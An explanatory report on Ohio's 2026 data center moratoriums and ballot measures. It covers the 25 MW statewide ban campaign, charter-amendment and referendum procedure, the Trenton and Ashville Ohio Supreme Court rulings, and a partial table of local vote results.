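# The 2026 Ohio Votes on Data Center Bans and the Campaign for a Statewide Ban

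## What is a data center moratorium, and who can impose one in Ohio?

On November 3, 2026, voters in 18 Ohio communities decided 21 ballot measures about data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run websites, cloud storage and artificial intelligence (AI). They sided against data centers on all 21, as Donaldson (2026) reported in *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck*. Most of the measures were bans or tight restrictions, and activists, many of them from rural southern Ohio, had helped put about ten of them on the ballot. The same activists are collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment that would ban new large data centers statewide. It could go before voters in 2027, according to Gearino (2026) in *Inside Ohio’s Revolt Against Data Centers*. Well before the November vote, councils and township trustees in more than 100 places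 had stopped data centers on their own authority, nearly always with a temporary halt, or moratorium.

### What a data center does, and what 25 megawatts means

A data center holds rows of servers, computers that store files and run software for people elsewhere. Nearly all the electricity they use ends up as heat, so the building also needs cooling, which uses more electricity and often water. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, described two main business models in *Data Centers* (2026), its slides for Ohio lawmakers. Either a company runs its own servers, or a developer owns the building and leases it to one or more tenants. Under a lease, the company that asks a village for permits may not be the one whose software will run in the building.

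AI has made these sites much larger. An ordinary website can run on a few servers, but training a large AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, all working on the same calculation. The chips sit close together because they constantly exchange results. Each of the newest chips draws about a kilowatt or more, close to the average draw of a house. The industry calls the largest sites "hyperscale," and most of them serve Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft.

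The Ohio campaigners set their threshold at 25 megawatts (MW). Megawatts measure power, the rate at which a site uses electricity. A data center that draws 25 MW continuously uses 25 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy in an hour and 219,000 MWh in a year. A typical American home uses about 10.5 MWh a year, so 25 MW matches the average draw of roughly 20,000 homes.

News reports have sometimes confused power with energy. *Proposed amendment to ban huge data centers in Ohio can move* (2026), from the Youngstown public radio station WYSU, described the statewide proposal as a ban on data centers "using more than 25 megawatts a month." Megawatts already measure the rate of electricity use, so "a month" doesn't belong in the unit. The Geauga County Maple Leaf's *Grassroots Group Pushes Statewide Ban on Large-Scale Data Centers* more accurately described the limit as applying to "monthly demand or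 peak load." Utilities use "demand" for a customer's rate of use, which they measure over the month, and they commonly bill large customers on the highest rate in that period.

A 25 MW data center is small compared with those now being built. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Quick Facts* (2026), a fact sheet from the state's advocate for household utility customers, says a hyperscale site can use as much electricity as 100,000 homes, which works out to about 120 MW. Meta announced its Prometheus campus in New Albany, outside Columbus, in 2025 as a site of more than 1,000 MW, forty times the campaigners' limit. A 25 MW limit would therefore cover every hyperscale project while still allowing the smaller facilities that hospitals, banks and internet providers use. Montgomery County, Maryland, uses the same threshold, defining a large data center as one with at least 25 MW of monthly demand, according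 to S&P Global.

### Why developers choose Ohio

Ohio's data center industry is centered on the flat land around Columbus. Ohio Cooperative Living's *Demanding* describes one data center each from Google, Meta and Amazon within about three miles of one another near New Albany, alongside high-voltage lines, and at least 50 more sites within 50 miles. The law firm Bricker Graydon's *Data Centers in Ohio* counted 172 data centers in the state in January 2025, 104 of them in central Ohio.

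Bricker Graydon attributed the growth to favorable taxes (above all the state's sales-tax exemption for data center equipment), a strong grid with cooperative utilities, and towns eager for new kinds of business. The Consumers' Counsel attributes the Columbus cluster to available land, access to transmission lines, and closeness to customers. The two explanations are compatible, because a developer needs land and power to build at all, and a tax break can then decide the choice between two states that have both.

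The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Preparing for Data Center Development in Ohio* notes that projects have since expanded into other parts of the state. Some of the proposals are very large for their locations. In Mount Orab, a village in Brown County east of Cincinnati, a developer proposed a site of roughly 1,200 acres. Another proposal, in Adams County on the Ohio River, centers on the former Stuart power plant. Data centers were now being proposed in rural townships and villages that had never needed to write rules for them.

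Sources differ on how Ohio ranks among states by number of data centers. The Consumers' Counsel counts more than 200, the fifth most of any state. The count probably comes from Data Center Map, an online directory linked in its fact sheet. *Ohio Communities Rebuke Data Centers on Election Day*, by Power Clean Future Ohio, a group that works with local governments on clean energy, ranks the state fourth in operating data centers. The VW Independent's *Lame duck data center legislation?* (2026) ranks it sixth, citing the Pew Research Center, with 27 data centers in Cincinnati and 24 in Cleveland.

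Sources also disagree on whether the 200 includes planned data centers. WVXU's *What we do and don't know about the environmental impact of data centers* (2026) describes them as "planned or existing," whereas Axios' *Ohio's data center surge faces local resistance* (2026) reported about 200 in operation and around 100 more planned or under construction. Fifth is a reasonable working estimate, but it is a poor guide to electricity use because a count of sites gives a small server hall in downtown Cleveland the same weight as a campus that draws a hundred times as much power.

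### Who controls the land

Local governments decide where a data center may go, mainly through zoning. A zoning code divides a community into districts and sets out what an owner may build in each. The Ohio Mayors Alliance's testimony to state lawmakers, *Select Joint Committee on Data Centers*, says this power covers the choice of site, the distance from property lines, design, screening and coordination with utilities. The companies describe it similarly. WYSU's *Questions left unanswered after big tech hearing on data centers in Ohio* (2026) reports that Google's Liz Schwab told legislators at a June 2026 hearing that local governments have the authority to determine "if these projects move forward." Schwab had a reason to say this, since lawmakers were pressing the companies' lobbyists on matters they preferred to leave to utilities and towns, but her description of zoning is accurate.

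Cities and villages have a stronger form of this power. Article XVIII of the Ohio Constitution grants them home rule, the right to govern their own local affairs, so they don't need the legislature's permission to zone. They may also adopt a charter, a kind of local constitution that only voters can amend. However, local regulations may not conflict with the state's general laws, and how far the legislature can use those laws to restrict home rule is in dispute. The Ohio Mayors Alliance's *Data Centers, Local Control, and What’s Next at the Statehouse* (2026) warns that a pending bill, House Bill 392, would override much local zoning of data centers.

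Townships, which govern most of the land outside cities and villages, have no such constitutional grant. They can zone only as state statutes allow, and some leave zoning to their county. The moratorium that commissioners in Butler County, north of Cincinnati, adopted in June 2026 covered only the six townships whose zoning the county controlled. WYSU's *Butler County Commissioners approve short-term data center moratorium* (2026) notes that every other city, village and township in the county administers its own zoning code.

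A township's authority also stops at its border, and if a city annexes township land, the city's rules can replace the township's. The moratorium in Canton Township, for example, does not apply to land that the city of Canton had already annexed for data centers. Monclova Township, near Toledo, adopted a moratorium partly because of fears that the city of Maumee would annex a 200-acre site.

### Moratorium, ban, rezoning, referendum

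Jerome Township, northwest of Columbus, adopted what Signal Ohio identifies as the state's first data center moratorium in September 2025. The trustees voted to stop the "receipt, processing, issuance or approval of any application for a zoning certificate" for a data center, as quoted in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Central Ohio Township Places Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). Developers need that certificate before they can build. The township stopped handling applications for nine months while it wrote standards for noise, lighting and buffers. It later approved permits for a data center while the moratorium was still in place, according to WYSU (2026), which cited the *Columbus Dispatch*.

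A ban has no end date. For instance, the charter amendment that Trenton voters approved in November prohibits data centers above 25 MW until voters change the charter again. Reporters and campaigners often call such measures "moratoriums" too, which makes them sound milder than they are.

Rezoning changes what an owner may build on a piece of land, and it can help or hinder a developer. Officials in Wilmington, in southwest Ohio, rezoned four rural residential sites as light industrial to make room for a data center. South Bloomfield, a village south of Columbus, eliminated its industrial zones so that developers would have nowhere to apply to build one.

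A referendum lets voters keep or cancel a measure their local government has passed. Opponents in Wilmington forced one on each of the four rezonings, and voters rejected all four, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*. A referendum can also cover an agreement with a developer. The one in Ashville, another village south of Columbus, was on the village's deal to cooperate with EdgeConneX on two data centers and a gas-fired power plant, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections*.

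Councils have mostly preferred moratoriums to bans, partly because of legal risk. In Lordstown, a village near Youngstown, the council banned data centers in late 2025 after a developer, Bristolville 25, had proposed one. Bristolville argued that its proposal came before the ban and asked the Ohio Supreme Court to make the village process it. The council repealed the ban on December 1, The Vindicator (2025) reported, and in January it adopted a moratorium of up to 180 days instead. Phil Pegg, a trustee in nearby Vienna Township, told WYSU, "We can't just ban an industry. What we can do is regulate it." Legal experts cited by the Scioto Post take the same position on cities and villages.

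That is a prediction about what courts would do, and many communities have gone ahead with bans anyway. Moratoriums can also be challenged in court. The developer K-Nova II has sued the village of Commercial Point over an 18-month moratorium, according to the Scioto Post's *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court*. K-Nova II argues that the village is breaking state zoning law by refusing to process the company's site plan.

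### How the moratoriums spread

Jerome Township's idea took about six months to catch on, then spread quickly. In March 2026, about 15 communities had moratoriums, by WYSU's count. At the end of April, the lawyer and researcher Bommarito (2026) surveyed local halts on data centers and energy projects across the country in *Moratorium Nation*. The accompanying Ohio inventory, *Ohio Moratoria* (2026), has 35 entries, about 30 of them in force. By September 18, the *Ohio Capital Journal*, a Columbus news site, had counted more than 125 active moratoriums. In early December, The Vindicator's *Communities need Legislature to act fast on data centers* (2026) put the total at 138 or more, plus 23 communities with outright bans.

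These counts don't measure the same thing. The September figure covers moratoriums then active, while the December one covers communities that adopted a moratorium over the past year, including some whose moratoriums may have lapsed. Some counts were also more thorough than others. S&P Global cites a Bipartisan Policy Center report from late July that found only 54 local moratoriums in the entire country, but Bommarito had found more than half that number in Ohio alone three months earlier. Still, differences in counting can't explain the rise from 15 to 125 between March and September. Most of the state still has no local moratorium. Brooks (2026) told a Senate committee in *House Bill 646, Data Study Commission* that Ohio has 1,308 townships, so even if all 138 communities were townships, they would make up only about a tenth of the total.

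Most of the moratoriums in the April inventory follow Jerome Township's model, in which the local government stops accepting or approving applications while it rewrites its code. Nineteen last a year or up to a year, and another eight last about six months. Shawnee Township, near Lima, chose 18 months, and in June Montgomery Township chose two years, Ashland Source reported. Some moratoriums cover more than new buildings. Vermilion, on Lake Erie, for example, also barred existing businesses from expanding into data center use. The inventory also counts a looser measure in Cincinnati, a special review for data centers in downtown, industrial and manufacturing zones.

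Communities usually impose a moratorium because of a gap in their zoning code. Few Ohio codes mentioned data centers, and where a code doesn't, an application may qualify under an older category. Waterville, near Toledo, found that its rules already allowed data centers in manufacturing districts. About a dozen communities in the inventory imposed moratoriums without a formal project before them. Lake Township, also near Toledo, did so in response to a Facebook post that linked to a property listing and suggested that the land might become a data center.

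Ohio's local governments were already familiar with moratoriums. By February 2026, 149 municipalities and townships had passed them on recreational cannabis businesses, most with no end date, according to the Moritz College of Law (2026) at Ohio State University.

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told WYSU that a moratorium marks a community as an unpredictable place to build, and that such places "will ultimately close themselves off to development." Some towns would welcome that result, while others plan to allow data centers on stricter terms. Vienna Township, for example, has considered caps on noise and megawatts. Each community's intentions will become clearer in early 2027, when many of the 12-month moratoriums from the previous winter and spring expire. Monclova Township's ends in February, Vermilion's in March and Findlay's in April. Unless a community has adopted new zoning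 rules or extended its moratorium by then, developers will be able to apply under the old code.

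## Who organized the local votes, and how did their petitions reach the ballot?

Officials can also end a moratorium before it expires. The activists behind many of the November measures wanted limits that a council couldn't lift on its own. Their campaign began in Brown and Adams, rural counties east of Cincinnati where officials were keeping developers' plans for very large projects confidential.

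### Mount Orab and Adams County

In Mount Orab, the regional port authority had sold 1,018 acres of industrial land, known locally as the "mega-site," to DB STU LLC. Brown County Press' *Residents request transparency, voice concerns at Village of Mt. Orab special meeting* reports that Wade Linville, the editor of the local newspaper, traced the company to Delaware and called its registered agent. The agent's staff wouldn't confirm that they had ever dealt with the company. The deeds listed the address of Vorys, Sater, Seymour and Pease, a Columbus law firm, for the tax bills. Brown County Press' *Mt. Orab council member takes steps to stop possible data center construction* reports that the firm had recently worked on a 192 MW data center campus in New Albany.

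Council members knew more about the project, but they had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) that barred them from sharing what they had learned. On January 27, 2026, about 275 people came to a special council meeting at the middle school. One person asked for a yes or no on whether the project would be a data center. Brodi Conover, an attorney for the village, replied, "I can't divulge that information," and the crowd booed, according to WCPO, a Cincinnati television station. WCPO also reported that nearly 1,000 people signed a petition for a pause, but the petition could not force the council to act.

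Eric Lang signed an NDA when he joined the council and then rescinded it. No other member followed. On February 3, Lang proposed a 180-day moratorium, arguing that if the project wasn't a data center, a pause "should be a no-brainer." People who couldn't get into the building watched a livestream outside and cheered.

Two weeks later, the council defended the NDAs in a public statement, saying they are standard practice because they let a company and a community study each other before either commits (Village of Mount Orab, 2026). The statement added that five council members were new and had only recently learned the details, and that any vote on zoning, utility connections or tax incentives would take place in public. This is a reasonable defense of the council, which had not yet approved anything, but it does little to answer the residents' complaint about timing. The land had changed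 hands more than a year earlier, and neighbors said the owner was already tearing down structures on it.

Other counties had similar arguments. In January, the commissioners of Washington County, in southeast Ohio, signed an NDA with a developer interested in a site at Waterford. Commissioner Charlie Schilling told residents that such agreements "are a necessary evil" for officials who are also responsible for economic development, according to The Marietta Times' *Washington County officials* (2026). Nearly four months after signing, the commissioners were asking the developer to hold a public meeting, according to The Marietta Times' *Washington County Commissioners urge data center developers for a public meeting* (2026).

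Publicly released emails from Adams County show how long this stage can last. *Records show growing developer interest in Adams County ahead of public debate* (Applegate, 2026) found that developers began asking about two closed power plants on the Ohio River, Stuart and Killen, in January 2025. The county's economic development director set up calls between developers and utilities. By that autumn the county was hiring the law firm Bricker Graydon to model tax incentives, and the firm's lawyers advised it to move quickly because developers pursue several sites at once. County officials repeatedly and correctly said that nobody had filed a formal proposal. But on February 3, 2026, the utility AES Ohio disclosed a request for up to 1,300 MW at the Stuart substation, according to *Calls for clarity grow after Commissioners decline county-wide moratorium* (The People's Defender, 2026). That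 is 52 times the limit the campaigners later chose.

Many residents first heard about the project that month. Applegate (2026) reported in *Data Center debate emerges in Adams County amid calls for transparency* that they overflowed the county commissioners' meeting on February 9, even though data centers weren't on the agenda. In early March the commissioners declined to adopt a county-wide moratorium.

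Nikki Gerber, who rents out canoes and kayaks in Manchester, a river town between the two old plants, was one of the residents searching public records. She told WVXU that it had taken four years to convince people the river was no longer dirty, and she feared that the project at the Stuart site would undo that work. WVXU's *Adams County residents fear environmental and utility costs of possible data center* (2026) identifies Amazon Web Services as the company evaluating the site.

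Gerber and other regulars at these meetings formed a group called Adams County for Responsible Development. WOUB's *A proposed constitutional amendment banning large scale data centers statewide* reported that the group became Ohioans for Responsible Development when its plans grew. It later became Conserve Ohio. Its plans grew largely because of Austin Baurichter, a lawyer who had moved from the Cincinnati suburbs to Brown County the year before. At the Mount Orab meeting where the council finally adopted its moratorium, Baurichter met an attorney who had worked on it. Their conversations led to a proposed amendment to the state constitution, which Baurichter called the "go big or go home" option in The Center Square's *Data center ban proposal closer to reaching November election*.

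The Mount Orab moratorium was still awaiting its final vote on February 17. Less than a month later, on March 16, the group submitted to the state attorney general 8,832 signatures that about 20 volunteers had collected in eight days. The Ohio Attorney General's *Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center* (2026) lists the five members of the petition committee: Austin and Karley Baurichter, Gerber, Jessica Baker and Andrew Gula. All five live in small towns in the same corner of the state. Gula first assumed that data centers were "just part of the future," according to 660 AM The Answer's *Signature process begins to ban large data centers in Ohio*.

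### From one statewide petition to many local ones

The statewide drive needed more than 413,000 signatures by July 1. In June, with 83,742 collected, Conserve Ohio announced that it would aim for the 2027 ballot instead. About five local petitions were already under way by then. Volunteers came up with the idea, Gula said in Matter News' *Local Politics* (2026). The petitions adapted the statewide wording to each city or village and kept the same 25 MW limit. The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026) reported that by November, voters in nine communities had passed measures modeled on the statewide amendment.

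Conserve Ohio mainly contributed that text and its lawyers. Nick Owens, the attorney for the statewide petition, argued with city officials on behalf of local petitioners. He and Baurichter also represented residents of Trenton in court. A separate group, Data Center Resistance, filed supporting briefs through Marc Dann, a Democrat and former Ohio attorney general.

The local campaigners already had some contact with one another. On June 1 a committee of state lawmakers heard more than four hours of testimony, mostly against data centers. The Ohio House's *Select Committee on Data Centers Committee Meeting* (2026) lists Gerber and Baurichter among the witnesses, along with Barry and Lorie Blankenship of Trenton and Quintin Koger Kidd of Wilmington, who all filed local petitions in July.

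Local residents collected the signatures and dealt with their councils. In Trenton, north of Cincinnati, a group called Woodsdale and Trenton Environmental Resistance (WATER) had spent months opposing a 250 MW data center on former farmland in the city's industrial park. The city was also trying to annex 600 acres for a possible second project, according to WVXU's *Trenton residents ask Ohio Supreme Court to weigh in* (2026). Barry Blankenship, who lives half a mile from the first site, objected to its being so close to a school, houses and a park. In WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot*, Blankenship said that other places in the county had adopted moratoriums but Trenton's council had not. Blankenship understood that the amendment wouldn't stop the data center already under construction and that the aim was to prevent more.

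The campaign in Upper Sandusky, a city of fewer than 7,000 people in northwest Ohio, started later and had a more experienced organizer. Angela Huffman is a sixth-generation farmer who runs Farm Action, a national group that campaigns against corporate consolidation in agriculture. Farm Action had been following data centers for about a year because of the farmland they occupy. In June, Huffman read in the newspaper that one was planned about ten miles from the farm. Smartland Energy wanted to build a 150 MW gas-fired power plant on 46 acres and sell the electricity to a data center on the 100 acres next door. Smartland stressed that it would not build or own the data center, and that whoever did would still need the city's approval.

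Huffman and other organizers didn't want to wait for that decision. They found signatures easy to get because residents already knew and worried about data centers. A soybean processing plant under construction was also straining local roads and services. "Really our challenge was just finding ways to get in front of people," Huffman told the *Ohio Capital Journal*. Another local group, the Wyandot County Young Progressives, ran an online petition to the city council, *NO Data Center in Upper Sandusky*. Like the earlier one in Mount Orab, it was only a request for officials to act. To amend the city charter, the organizers needed signatures on a formal petition. Voters approved the amendment in November.

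Some petitions began without an organization. In Urbana, west of Columbus, two residents started separate petitions, one of them for a charter amendment, after a fight over a proposed data center. One of the residents told WYSO that within days they had "well surpassed the minimum" (*Two Urbana residents start petitions in response to data center dispute*, 2026).

### How a charter amendment reaches the voters

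Since only voters can amend a charter, a council can't repeal a ban written into one, which made this route attractive to the campaigners. Article XVIII of the Ohio Constitution sets the procedure:

1. Residents circulate a petition containing the proposed amendment. They need signatures equal to 10 percent of the votes cast in the last general municipal election.
2. They file the petition with the city, and the clerk sends it to the county board of elections. The board checks the signatures and reports how many are valid.
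3. If there are enough, the council must "forthwith" pass an ordinance that sends the amendment to the voters. Council members may dislike the proposal, but that is no ground for refusing.
4. The city votes, and a simple majority decides.

The petition process worked as intended in Sunbury, north of Columbus. 1808Delaware (2026) reported that the elections board verified the signatures, the council passed the ordinance, and a resident thanked city officials for their "timely processing" of the petition.

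Petitions need few signatures because few people vote in municipal elections, which Ohio holds in odd-numbered years. Heath, east of Columbus, required 220 because 2,199 people had voted there in November 2025. Nearby Johnstown required about 123. But campaigns need to collect extra signatures because some come from people who aren't registered or don't live in the city. In Johnstown, the board accepted 133 of 180. Trenton's petitioners said they had gathered more than 450, and the board accepted 336. If about a quarter are rejected, a campaign that needs 128 valid signatures should collect at least 175.

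Meeting the deadline for the November ballot was harder. The state constitution sets the vote for the next regular municipal election if one falls 60 to 120 days after the council passes its ordinance. No such election took place in 2026, so the amendments needed special elections within the same period. A city could hold its special election alongside the state races on November 3 only if its council passed the ordinance by September 4. Petitioners who began in mid-June, after the statewide drive had slipped to 2027, had less than three months to collect signatures, have them checked and get an ordinance passed.

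A referendum on something the council has already passed is harder to force. In a village, residents must petition within 30 days of passage, with signatures equal to 35 percent of the number of residents who voted in the last election for governor. A charter amendment requires far fewer signatures, and residents can propose one at any time. State law also exempts emergency measures from referendums, and the Ohio Constitution allows referendums only on legislative acts, which make law, and not on administrative acts, which carry out existing law.

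Township residents have no charter to amend, and in places without zoning, the most important vote is whether to adopt it. The Guernsey County Commissioners' *GC Commissioners Data Center Press Release* (2026) explains that without zoning, a landowner can sell to a data center company, and the company can build without asking for local land-use permission. In Adams County, the trustees of Monroe Township, which includes the Killen plant, set up a commission in March to begin drafting zoning rules. Sprigg Township, home of the Stuart plant, adopted a one-year pause that WCPO's *Adams County data center gets federal permit as voters sign petitions* called a "voluntary moratorium."

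Where a township already has zoning, residents can force a referendum on a zoning change, but mistakes in the petition can keep the referendum off the ballot. In *State ex rel. Shamro v. Delaware Cty. Bd. of Elections* (2025), the Supreme Court of Ohio let an elections board exclude such a referendum because the petition's summary of the zoning change was misleading. Neither kind of township vote lets residents write their own ban.

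### Trenton: 128 signatures or 820?

The Trenton petitioners filed on July 8. The elections board found 336 valid signatures and reported that 1,277 of Trenton's 8,197 registered voters had voted in November 2025. On August 3 the council rejected the petition because it was 484 signatures short of 820, or 10 percent of registered voters. The residents had instead calculated the 10 percent from the number of people who voted in November, which required 128 signatures, less than half the number the board found valid. Three days after the rejection, five of the residents asked the Ohio Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes officials carry out a legal duty.

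The disagreement was about the word "electors." Section 9 of Article XVIII requires signatures from "ten per centum of the electors of the municipality," and Trenton's charter uses nearly the same words. Ohio's election law defines an elector as a person entitled to vote, whether or not that person votes. The council was right under that definition. But Section 14 of the same article bases the percentage for any such petition "upon the total vote cast at the last preceding general municipal election." The council answered that Trenton's charter cites Section 9 and never mentions Section 14, and that home rule allowed the city to omit it. The developer of the data center under construction joined the case on the council's side. The Ohio Municipal League, which represents cities and villages, and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce filed briefs supporting the council.

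Their reading briefly became law in 1995, when the Supreme Court held in *Huebner*, a case from the village of West Jefferson, that Sections 9 and 14 contradicted each other and that Section 9 prevailed because it was more specific. The requirement was therefore 10 percent of registered voters. The court reconsidered the next year and reversed itself, holding that the two sections fit together because Section 9 sets the percentage and Section 14 explains what it is a percentage of. Trenton, the developer and the league asked the justices to return to the 1995 ruling if their argument failed under the later one.

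The justices refused on September 1. *State ex rel. Blankenship v. Trenton City Council* (2026) explains that a city can't use home rule to avoid the requirements of the constitution that grants it. The Supreme Court of Ohio had rejected a similar argument from the city of Kent in 2015. Kent's charter had expressly required 10 percent of registered voters, whereas Trenton's didn't mention Section 14. The justices acknowledged this difference but decided it didn't matter, because the constitution's words must have the same meaning when a charter repeats them. The league had complained that the 1996 ruling gave "electors" different meanings in different sentences. The justices repeated their earlier reply that Section 14 doesn't redefine the word, and that the league's approach would treat the section as if it didn't exist.

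That last point is the most persuasive, because it is hard to see what Section 14 would do under the council's reading. There is still a practical case for a higher threshold. In Trenton, 128 people are 1.6 percent of registered voters, a very small group to force a vote on the city's basic law. But signatures only put the question on the ballot, and a majority still has to agree.

All seven justices agreed that the residents should win, and WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026) called the decision unanimous, but only five justices backed the reasoning in full. Justices Patrick Fischer and Patrick DeWine joined only the paragraph that applies the 1996 rule to Trenton's numbers and finds that the council had a duty to act. They did not join the passages on home rule or the refusal to overrule the 1996 decision. Neither wrote an opinion explaining why,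 so it is unclear whether they want to revisit the rule.

The council did win on timing. The residents had asked for a place on the November 3 ballot, but the court agreed with the council that November 2026 was a state election, not a municipal one. It issued a limited writ ordering the council to call a special election within 60 to 120 days of passing its ordinance. The council could still choose November 3, but only if it acted by that Friday, September 4. The measure made the November ballot.

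The residents also wanted the city to pay their attorney fees because they had sent the council the relevant law before it voted. The justices refused. They thought the council had disregarded the law, but they found no evidence of dishonesty, and the council had promptly published its reasons without being required to.

### Ashville's emergency

Ashville, a village of about 4,500, had adopted a 180-day moratorium at a council meeting packed with residents in red shirts. On April 6, 2026, the council voted five to one to approve its deal with EdgeConneX for the two data centers and the power plant. The document in the court record is a "term summary," a mostly nonbinding outline of an agreement the two sides still had to negotiate, though The Center Square described the deal as a multi-million-dollar contract.

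Under its agreement with the village, EdgeConneX would share the reports it filed with the state board that licenses power plants. It would also pay for the village's engineering reviews and its legal costs for the negotiations, plus $50,000 to $100,000 for professional advisers. The village agreed to exempt the project from its moratorium and to use its best efforts to approve any permit application that met its rules. Opponents considered the exemption reason enough to want a vote.

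The council passed the deal as an emergency measure, which takes effect at once and which voters can't challenge by referendum. Laura McNamara-Smith and other residents circulated a petition anyway. They began on April 15 and turned it in on May 5, and the elections board verified 669 signatures, equal to about 15 percent of the village's population. In June the village's fiscal officer, April Grube, refused to certify the petition. Grube said the resolution was an emergency measure and also an administrative act that created no law and only approved a list of terms.

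Both reasons had some legal basis. The council had more than the two-thirds majority that an emergency measure requires, and the resolution included a section declaring the emergency. Ohio courts have accepted such measures for private development. In *State ex rel. Halstead v. Jackson* (2022), according to Justia's summary, a city rezoned land for a development by emergency ordinance, and the Ohio Supreme Court refused to order a referendum.

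The problem with Ashville's resolution was its wording. State law requires a council to give its reasons for declaring an emergency. The village said that the measure was necessary for "the public peace, health, and safety," and that the council needed to accept the terms quickly to avoid unnecessary delay to the project. In *State ex rel. McNamara-Smith v. Grube* (2026), decided on August 7, the Supreme Court of Ohio wrote that the first reason "merely parrots" the statute and that the second could apply to almost any emergency measure. Without the emergency label, the resolution would have taken effect in 30 days, and the council didn't explain in it why that was too long to wait. Grube argued that voters could work out the reason from the term summary, since the village stood to receive money from EdgeConneX. The justices replied that the law requires the reasons to be in the resolution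 itself. They also saw nothing in the summary to suggest that waiting a month would have put the money at risk.

The ruling leaves councils a way to avoid referendums. The justices said they can't judge whether a council's reason for an emergency is good, only whether it is specific. They cited a construction project whose emergency clause was sufficient because it mentioned how late it was in the building season. They also held, apparently for the first time, that a fiscal officer may reject a petition when a measure is properly labeled and passed as an emergency. A village that gives a more specific reason than Ashville did could well keep a similar deal from going to a vote.

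The court took no position on Grube's other argument. It said that the elections board decides whether a measure is legislative or administrative, and that a village official has no authority to do so. EdgeConneX and Grube objected that sending the petition on would be pointless if the deal turned out to be administrative. The justices answered that the board still had time to decide. Justice Jennifer Brunner dissented in part and would have had the court take up the legislative-or-administrative question right away, on a fast schedule.

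The court ordered Grube to certify the petition for the November ballot. The deadline had passed two days earlier, but the justices blamed Grube's delay and didn't hold the missed deadline against the residents. The Pickaway County Board of Elections then voted unanimously to let the referendum go ahead.

In both cases, Baurichter represented the residents and Vorys, the firm whose address appears on the Mount Orab deeds, represented the developers.

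### Petitions that didn't make it

Some petitions failed on procedure. In Heath, Margo Mayberry, 83, began collecting signatures in mid-June for a ban on data centers above 25 MW. Her first batch fell short of the 220 valid signatures required, so she gathered more and reached 276. The city's law director, David Morrison, cited a state law that forbids additions to a petition after filing, and the city refused to count the batches together. Owens, for Conserve Ohio, cited a 2000 Supreme Court decision and argued that Mayberry could withdraw both batches and file them again as a new petition. The city refused to return the papers, saying they were now its property, according to The Reporting Project's *Heath rejects petitions to put a data center ban*. Petitioners in neighboring Granville had also fallen short at first but succeeded on their second attempt.

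The Reporting Project's *Petition to ban large scale data centers in Johnstown has enough signatures* reported that the petitioners filed on September 2, two days before the deadline, but the council couldn't gather enough members for a meeting until after Labor Day. A charter petition that misses the deadline can still go to a vote. If the council had passed its ordinance on September 8, the earliest date its clerk thought possible, the city would have had to hold a special election between November 7 and January 6. A special election is expensive for a small city because the cost isn't shared with other races. Owens made the same point to Heath, where the petitioners could start again and force a special election at the city's expense.

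A petition in Wilmington failed because of what it proposed. Koger Kidd and Susan Croutwater wrote a new chapter for the city's zoning code that would limit data centers' noise, lighting, emissions, water use and generator testing, rather than ban them. The petition was an initiative, in which voters pass an ordinance directly, and it had enough valid signatures. But it would also have let residents sue a data center that broke the rules, with fines of $5,000 or $10,000 a day, an idea Koger Kidd and Croutwater borrowed from the federal Clean Air and Clean Water Acts.

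The city's law director objected that Ohio cities cannot create a right to sue, as the Supreme Court held in 2018. Under a 2016 state law, a petition is invalid if any part of it exceeds the city's powers. The county elections board unanimously kept the measure off the ballot, and the Supreme Court upheld the board's decision on September 18, according to Court News Ohio's *Proposed Data Center Regulations for Wilmington Will Not Be on November Ballot* (2026). Fischer dissented, arguing that courts, not elections boards, should judge whether a proposal is legal, and only after voters have approved it. Wilmington's voters could therefore reject the four rezonings in November but could not vote on rules for how a data center must operate.

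## What was on the November ballot, and how did each community vote?

In early April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five confirmed local votes on data centers nationwide for the year. None were in Ohio, where Wilmington's referendum was still a petition. By November, Ohio had 21 measures, more than any other state, according to *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (Costello and Nissley, 2026).

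### The 21 measures

Thirteen cities and villages voted on bans or heavy restrictions, by Rogelberg's count. Two townships voted on zoning. Wilmington voted on its four rezonings, Ashville on its deal with EdgeConneX, and Perry, a village northeast of Cleveland, on financial guarantees from developers. Wilmington's four questions all concerned the same project, so the 21 measures amount to 18 local decisions.

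The percentages in the table are unofficial. Certified results also include provisional ballots and the last absentee ballots, which usually shift a local result only slightly. Several of the percentages come from *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026) by AIStockWire, an investor news site that tracks these votes. The article gives exact shares for the closest and the widest of eight charter amendments, in Oregon and Granville, so the results in Conneaut, Defiance, Pataskala and Sunbury must lie between those two. The Trenton figure comes from Knobel's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* (2026). The descriptions of the bans in Hubbard and Urbana follow Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

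| Community (county) | Type of measure | What it does | Share voting to restrict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granville (Licking) | Charter amendment | Bans data centers above 25 MW | 82.45% | AIStockWire |
| Trenton (Butler) | Charter amendment | Bans data centers above 25 MW | 80% | Knobel |
| Oregon (Lucas) | Charter amendment | Bans data centers above 25 MW | 60.7% | AIStockWire |
| Conneaut (Ashtabula) | Charter amendment | Bans data centers above 25 MW | 61–82% | AIStockWire |
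| Defiance (Defiance) | Charter amendment | Bans data centers above 25 MW | 61–82% | AIStockWire |
| Pataskala (Licking) | Charter amendment | Bans data centers above 25 MW | 61–82% | AIStockWire |
| Sunbury (Delaware) | Charter amendment | Bans data centers above 25 MW | 61–82% | AIStockWire |
| Piqua (Miami) | Charter amendment | Bans data centers; sources differ on a 25 MW threshold | About 67% | The VW Independent |
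| Upper Sandusky (Wyandot) | Charter amendment | Bans data centers in the city | Nearly 77% | The VW Independent |
| Hubbard (Trumbull) | Ban | Bans data centers in the city | Majority | Trapnell |
| Urbana (Champaign) | Ban | Bans data centers in the city | Majority | Trapnell |
| Grove City (Franklin) | Ban or heavy restriction | Restricts large data centers | Majority | Rogelberg |
| Monroeville (Huron) | Ban or heavy restriction | Restricts large data centers | Majority | Rogelberg |
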